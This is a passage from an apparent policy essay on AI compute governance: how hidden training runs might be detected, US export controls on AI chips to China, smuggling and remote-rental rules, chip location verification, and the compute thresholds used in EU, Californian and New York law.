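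Suppose someone divides the 100,000 chips in the example among a hundred buildings. Each building would draw 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and a satellite analyst would have little reason to pick it out from other commercial buildings. The project would still need all 100,000 chips, and probably more, because infrequent communication between the buildings wastes some work. It would have to buy them from the same few suppliers or rent them from someone who had. Decentralised training therefore weakens detection by power and buildings much more than detection by sales records. An authority that knew where the chips went would be harder to fool than one that only looked for big data centres.

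Even sales records become less useful over time, because each year the world's stock of AI chips grows and the number needed for a given capability falls. Berglas's worry about machines already in circulation applies here on a larger scale. Tracing 100,000 new accelerators from three or four suppliers is manageable, but tracing every lot of a thousand, including second-hand ones, is much closer to Berglas's plan to collect everybody's desktop computer.

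### Reaching a capability first, and repeating it

McGinnis's claim covers two feats. One is reaching a level of capability that nobody has reached before, and the evidence of the past decade is against him on this. Leading developers have used more compute for each advance, and when methods improved, they used the savings to train something better. A hidden group with a thousand chips may discover a clever method, but a leader with a hundred times as many chips can usually apply an equally clever one on a larger scale. To be first, the hidden group would need a method good enough to outweigh the hundredfold difference, and it would have to keep the leaders from finding that method too.

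Repeating a capability is much easier. The latecomer already knows that it is possible. Branwen recalled the mathematician Norbert Wiener's point that once the Americans had exploded an atomic bomb, any powerful country could follow. The latecomer can also read whatever the leaders publish and train on their models' answers. If the leader releases the weights, or a thief takes them, the latecomer may not need to repeat the work at all. For repeated capabilities, the premise that AGI research can be hidden was premature rather than wrong. If the power needed falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs a 140-megawatt installation today would need 1.4 megawatts in about two and a half years. A determined government or company could plausibly hide an installation of that size.

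How much this matters depends on a disagreement that compute figures cannot settle. If Yudkowsky was right that the first system past some critical level decides the outcome for everyone, the first project is the one that matters, and with present methods it will be very large and hard to hide. Cheap copies would come after the outcome was settled. If capability instead rises gradually, and a given level stays dangerous for years after someone first reaches it, the authorities can detect the first dangerous project in advance, then have perhaps two to four years before they can no longer detect later ones.

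## Restricting chips in practice: export controls

Berglas and Branwen wanted governments to restrict hardware in order to delay or prevent dangerous machines. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022 because of concerns about China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that started the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its own citizens. None of these reasons concerns machines escaping human control. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

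Officials later stated a broader aim. The rules of December 2024 were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. By November 2026 the Bureau was calling the restricted goods "super intelligence" chips in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but its stated purpose was still to stop buyers from getting around the earlier restrictions.

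Export controls are the closest thing to a trial of hardware restrictions, but they test only whether a state can keep chips from others. Berglas's proposed moratorium would have required states to give up better chips themselves, which no government has tried.

### How the controls work

A company needs a licence from the Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, to send a listed item to China. The 2022 rule covered chips above a performance limit, computers containing them, and machines for making advanced chips. Officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so an exporter needed an unusually good case. American engineers also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if the factories used foreign equipment.

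TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and they need never pass through the United States. US export controls still cover them. *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the controls extend to foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so TSMC needs the US government's permission to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. In June 2025 Taiwan added its own licensing requirement for exports to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

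Controls on chipmaking equipment depend on two other allies, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and since September 2023 it has required licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Without these controls, Chinese factories could have replaced many American tools with Dutch or Japanese ones. Both countries give up sales by taking part, though Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

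Deciding which chips to restrict proved harder. The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia promptly made the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but had slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link test, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts. The main measure since then has been total processing performance, or TPP:

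$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number}.$$

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says this second measure is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to replace a restricted one.

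According to Export Compliance Daily, the strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92, and a lower category begins at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both categories. It also had faster memory than the H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

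| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023, thanks to slower links |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025; permitted again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Never approved |

### Reversals in Washington and refusals in Beijing

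In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have had quotas of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027 by default. The rule also restricted exports of some models' weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates its formal repeal to November 2026.

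Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for a 25 per cent fee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent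 American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, said in a Bureau statement (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Three people told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve the exports faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Beijing then became the main obstacle. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Some chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were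 sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is six times as many chips as the example run in the previous section needed, and if networked together they could have finished it in under a month.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling \$2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products there in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

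Congress was meanwhile preparing to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. A year later American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia's, and Nvidia had far less support in Washington. By early December 2026, Eastland reported, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, but none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools, and then impose American controls on foreign toolmakers. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

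### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, relied on press reports and other indirect evidence. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement was getting better or worse. The median is higher than the 100,000 chips in the example run, though the smuggled chips would have been scattered among many buyers. The *Financial Times* later found that at least \$1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction.

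Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least \$160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally sending \$2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. At the \$30,000 per chip used earlier, \$2.5 billion would buy at most about 83,000 chips. The charges are unproven, but if they are roughly right, one scheme moved enough hardware to fill a large data centre before anyone stopped it.

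Prices suggest that smuggling has not met the demand. One source in the CNA article said that in October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about \$900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That is over \$110,000 per chip, and about three times the price a year earlier. One person's account is weak evidence, and Beijing's import limits must account for some of the rise, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if smuggled chips were plentiful.

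A Chinese company could also use chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers at a data centre there, which would be 2,400 chips at eight per server. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and notes that the Bureau had lobbied for a law giving it the power to regulate such rentals.

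In November 2026 the Bureau went ahead without the law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the requirement. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies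 that report their shipments.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 750 H100s. With 750 chips, the example run would take more than 50 years, so the rule restricts frontier training, but smaller projects remain possible. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in about five months.

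The rule is too new for evidence of its effect, and courts may strike it down if they decide that renting out a computer is not an export. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by \$44 billion to \$62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said other customers would take the chips.

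### Huawei and DeepSeek

Estimates of China's own output conflict. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. An opinion article by a former congressman, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), puts Huawei's shipments at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, without giving a source. Huawei may have been shipping from stock, which would explain part of the difference. According to a 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors, ordered through intermediaries, so some of the early "Chinese" output relied on silicon made in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing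 Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies have to make on their customers.

DeepSeek became the favourite example of people who thought the controls had failed. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. Nvidia lost nearly \$600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning stage had cost about \$294,000 on 512 H800 chips. That figure excludes the training of V3, the model R1 was built on, which cost nearly \$6 million at rental prices. It also excludes failed experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips.

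R1 shows that a good team a few months behind the leaders can do a lot with a few thousand chips. It is much weaker evidence that chip controls don't work, because DeepSeek trained its models on H800s, which were legal to sell to China under the first version of the rule, until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, run into persistent failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

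DeepSeek's V4 models, released in 2026, show that it has stayed competitive, but test scores do not indicate whose chips a model was trained on. The company was also still interested in American hardware. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training.

A broader measure is how long Chinese models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) take to match the leaders. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability scale and measures the time between the first model to reach a score and the first follower to match it. Using this method, it estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Soon afterwards, it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones since 2023. In July 2026 the UK AI Security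 Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it.

A lag of this length is compatible with a large shortage of chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can match the leader's result seven months later with about a third of the compute. With a tenth of the compute, it would take about 15 months. Followers can catch up faster by training on answers from the leaders' models, or more slowly if they can't run enough experiments. The lag also doesn't measure how many people a company can serve, which a shortage of chips affects directly. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls, so the lag alone cannot measure their effect.

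### Checking where a chip is

Much of the smuggling problem comes from the fact that a chip's maker loses track of it after the sale. A chip could help to show where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes $t$ seconds proves that the chip is no further away than

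$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. He could still cheat by extracting the key and putting it in a machine near the server, or he could disconnect the chip, in which case the authorities learn only that it has gone silent.

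The Chip Security Act would require some such check, but the draft allows facility inspections, statements from the companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026 and finds it too weak, though she says she has no legal background. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections alone, which would give a smuggler time to move things around. She is right that inspections work much better when they are unexpected. The department would also have up to a year to impose any requirement.

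The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, but never put this in writing. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that a willing customer runs is easier to build than a check that a smuggler cannot defeat. Three companies that sell location technology also support the bill, as Sputnik noted, and stand to profit from it.

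Other proposals would go beyond checking location, by making a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, or by blocking it from joining a large cluster without authorisation. The Chip Security Act requires neither. Nvidia argued in 2025 that back doors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for government access to encrypted telephone calls that privacy advocates defeated. The comparison suits a remote off-switch better than a location check. But even a location check gives a foreign government a list of a customer's machines, and the customer has to trust that the mechanism does nothing else.

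In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls to track exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any back doors. The complaint gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, whether or not the regulator believed it.

### Did the controls buy time?

The case that export controls worked rests mainly on China's shortage of advanced chips. Nvidia's H200 came out in 2024 and is two generations behind the company's latest chips, yet Chinese alternatives still lacked some of its capabilities in late 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, for over \$35 billion. Companies with enough good domestic chips would not place such orders. The controls on machinery may have mattered more than those on chips, since a processor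 can be smuggled in a suitcase, while an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is too large to hide that way and needs its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

Opponents argue that the controls gave Chinese chip designers a protected market. The Townhall article compares them to a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the United States lost business it had meant to protect. The article's author voted for that law, so his regret carries some weight. But satellite buyers had several other suppliers, while nobody outside the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines.

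How much the controls changed depends heavily on what China would have done without them. It had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The refusal counts against the hope that easier exports would keep China dependent on American chips. A critic of the controls can reply that Beijing refuses the chips because it learned from four years of restrictions how easily the supply can stop. The controls probably made the Chinese industry more determined but also slowed it down. So far, Chinese chips do not seem to have made up for the shortage, but Huawei's output is rising and the American advantage will probably shrink.

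Export controls have proved the early pessimists only partly right. States have shown that they can restrict hardware across several countries for years at a time, which partly answers Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that there was no precedent. Otherwise, events have largely fit the rivalry premise. Traders smuggled chips, Nvidia designed products to fit just under the limits and lobbied to raise them, the American government sold exemptions for a share of the revenue, and China built substitutes.

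McGinnis expected competition between states to prevent restraint, but here it produced the restriction, because the burden fell mostly on a rival. For the same reason, the controls do little to delay AGI. American companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for and power, and the January 2026 rule explicitly gives their orders priority. If Yudkowsky is right that the first system past a critical level decides everything, the controls affect who is likely to build that system much more than when it is built.

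## Defining what is regulated: compute thresholds

An export official can read a chip's speed off a data sheet, yet Nvidia still designed chips that fell just outside the rules. A law on AGI research seemed to face a much worse problem, because nobody could say which research it would cover. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) explained this problem in the most detail. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, so they knew firsthand the kind of work a government would have to define.

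Goertzel and Pitt believed that AGI differs in kind from narrow AI, which handles one sort of task, but they could not devise a test to tell them apart. They asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. Even parts of OpenCog worked as narrow AI. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop largely to devise such tests, but they ended by recommending that researchers weigh the results of many different evaluations. Participants in an earlier workshop, which the US Naval Research Office funded, had reached even vaguer conclusions.

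A legislature could avoid the question by banning narrow AI as well, which Goertzel and Pitt thought absurd. They could not imagine the US government forcing Google back to 1997 search technology, or stopping a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better learning method. They conceded that governments had slowed research on nuclear power, but that technology belonged to a single industry, its economic benefits were modest, and everyone knew exactly what the rules covered.

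James Hughes, the sociologist who wanted state agencies to take charge of AGI, also thought that no line separates safe from dangerous research. These views are compatible because an agency can examine projects one at a time, without the predefined line that a ban requires. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided AI into narrow and general only for simplicity, and added in a footnote that the real difference might not be so clear.

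All these writers were trying to define a kind of research or a kind of mind. Since 2023, legislators have mostly counted arithmetic instead.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a legal duty. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts as $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union and $10^{26}$ FLOP in the American rules. Applying either threshold does not require deciding whether a model is a step towards AGI. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

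The developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach $10^{26}$ operations. A cloud company can check this figure from its own records without seeing the customer's code or data.

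Heim and Koessler defended the threshold as a first filter, while accepting that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these links is loose. They concluded that crossing the threshold should mainly trigger reporting, testing and a few precautions, such as securing the model's weights, and that the test results should determine what else the developer must do. Other regulators already use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates, whether or not anyone has shown that it is harmful.

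Using the line as a filter makes the definition problem much easier. If a ban's line is in the wrong place, the law forbids harmless work or permits dangerous work. A badly placed filter also misses some dangerous models, but developers of the harmless models it catches only have to do some paperwork and testing. Goertzel and Pitt were writing about bans, and a measure too rough for a ban can be good enough for deciding who must file a report.

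Laws with compute thresholds still rely partly on verbal definitions. California's law applies only to models that a developer trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The workshops could not define generality, but the term causes little trouble here because the models known to have passed $10^{26}$ operations are plainly general-purpose. The wording matters only for unusual cases, such as a very large protein model.

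### The lines in law

| Rule | Line, in operations | What crossing it triggers | Who counts | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on plans, security and test results | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test and reduce risks | Providers of models on the EU market | Counts |
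| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large developers | Anyone who has trained such a model or begun to | Counts |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | $10^{26}$ | Duties close to California's | Developers whose models are available in New York | Definition modelled on California's |

President Biden's executive order came first, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its general threshold, $10^{26}$ operations used in training, was higher than the training compute of any model then known. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The order directed the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date and required reports on very large computing clusters, regardless of their use.

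The European threshold covered existing models from the start. A model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

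In California, most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter transparency reporting requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

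Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025. Under that bill, a frontier model had to exceed both $10^{26}$ operations and \$100 million in compute costs, though some smaller models trained with a frontier model's help were also covered. In March 2026 the state replaced this with a version much closer to California's, including the \$500 million revenue test, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new version does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

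Heim and Koessler advised counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large first run in which a language model learns to predict text. They would have left out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models they knew of. Developers also repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a nuisance. The EU and California rejected this advice and decided to count fine-tuning too. One of the EU Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model.

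The lawmakers' choice to count compute beyond pre-training has held up better than counting pre-training alone, because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. A law that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of that run's compute.

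Heim and Koessler were right about the nuisance, though. Suppose a start-up spends \$1,000 adapting an open-weight model that someone else trained with $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The combined total exceeds California's threshold, so on a literal reading the start-up might count as a frontier developer. The European Commission addressed the equivalent problem in its July 2025 guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

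### Where compute and danger part ways

DeepSeek's V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of DeepSeek's own tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. Yet under the EU's compute threshold, only Llama 3.1, the weaker model, is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had predicted this kind of failure, calling the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified its choice of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ over any other number. She showed that the best scores from small models, those with at most 13 billion weights, rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent on a public leaderboard in two years. She attributed this to better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training, most of which add little to the compute that the thresholds count.

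Some of her comparisons overstate the point because they count weights instead of training compute. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the $6ND$ rule, Llama 3 8B took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train and Falcon took $3.8 \times 10^{24}$, about five times as much. A fivefold reduction in only about seven months is still large, but it is much smaller than the difference in weights.

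Hooker also thought the rules for counting operations were too vague. Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. If a regulator put all 671 billion into the formula, the total would be $6 \times 10^{25}$, which is eighteen times the total for 37 billion and well over the European line. The natural reading is to count the operations the chips performed, which gives the lower figure, but Hooker was right that the early rules didn't specify this. They also didn't specify how to treat a product that combines several models, each under the line.

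Heim and Koessler thought the details of measurement mattered little because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent disagreement over the count equals about seven weeks of growth. This is a reasonable answer for a regulator who wants to know roughly where the frontier is, but not for a company whose model is 10 per cent under the threshold.

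Hooker's example of evasion concerns the executive order's lower compute threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. One protein model had exceeded the threshold sixfold but did not appear to pose a distinctly greater risk than earlier models. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend more on data quality.

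Dean Ball raised another worry about incentives in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, arguing that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small. A run of $10^{26}$ operations costs \$70 million on Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions, or about \$140 million at \$2 an hour and the chip speeds that Meta reported. Developers want to save that money with or without a law. A company just over the threshold might trim a run to avoid the duties, but it would usually get a slightly worse model unless it also improved its methods.

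### The largest run and the best model

The best reply to critics of compute thresholds used to be that small models might overtake last year's large ones, but new dangers would appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument, noting that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. On this view, regulators who want early warning could ignore smaller models.

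In 2025, GPT-5 appeared to be an exception to the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model, because this brought larger gains for the money at the time. The finding is an estimate, since OpenAI has not published either total, and Epoch AI expected compute to start rising again as the company scaled up the new method. One exception doesn't disprove the link, but a regulator who looked only for the largest training run would have focused on GPT-4.5 instead of the more capable GPT-5.

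Compute at run time is a harder problem because the legal count excludes it. A model can answer a question better if it reasons at length, or if it tries many times and picks the best attempt. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and uses about two operations per weight for each token, so it needs about $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousand attempts at the same problem, at 100,000 tokens each, would take about $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is 100,000 times as much compute, but only about one part in 470,000 of the compute used to train the model.

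The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that increasing run-time compute could break the threshold approach, since a model under the line might perform as well as one above it. But he cautioned that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more run-time compute, because performance levels off until researchers find ways to extend it. Some later systems, however, had kept improving over a ten-thousandfold increase. Adding run-time compute to the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on what each customer did with the model. Ord suggested keeping the $10^{26}$ threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one for some other systems.

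Heim and Koessler expected improvements after training to help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A cautious regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold ten times lower. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, but the reasoning models that followed make this assumption look less safe than it did in 2024.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. By July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model over $10^{25}$, though perhaps a handful of others also exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models over that threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 over $10^{26}$. Many will come from the same few companies, which reduces the work for officials. But a model just over $10^{25}$ is now far below the frontier. The example run from the earlier sections,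 at $5 \times 10^{26}$, uses fifty times as much compute.

Regulators have good reasons both to raise compute thresholds and to lower them. A fixed threshold covers smaller firms as chips get cheaper, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, so it may need to rise. But as algorithms improve, smaller training runs can produce dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower it. The executive order and the EU AI Act both provided for updates, but neither specified which of these reasons should take priority.

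### Other ways to draw the line

Hooker preferred a threshold that moves automatically, set at some percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. In the 2025 forecast, a similar moving threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep the workload manageable. But developers often keep their compute totals secret, so a company might not know where the threshold was. A dangerous model would also drop below the threshold as others got bigger, without becoming any safer.

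A capability threshold applies when a model can do a specified thing, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This is much closer to what worries legislators. Heim and Koessler nevertheless rejected it as a first filter because nobody can test a model before it exists, and because a developer can adjust its score on a particular test more easily than it can do without compute. Tests are also expensive, so requiring them from every student who trains a model would be wasteful. Heim and Koessler therefore suggested using compute to choose which models to test, and capabilities to decide what happens next.

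Cost tests are easier to apply, but they measure the developer's financial resources. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's SB 53, combined a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations with a cost of over \$100 million. New York's first version did much the same. On the two estimates above, a run of exactly $10^{26}$ operations would cost \$70 million or \$140 million, so whether the cost test excludes it depends on the price of chips. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a \$100 million limit would allow about four times as much compute after four years, while better algorithms would also make each operation more effective.

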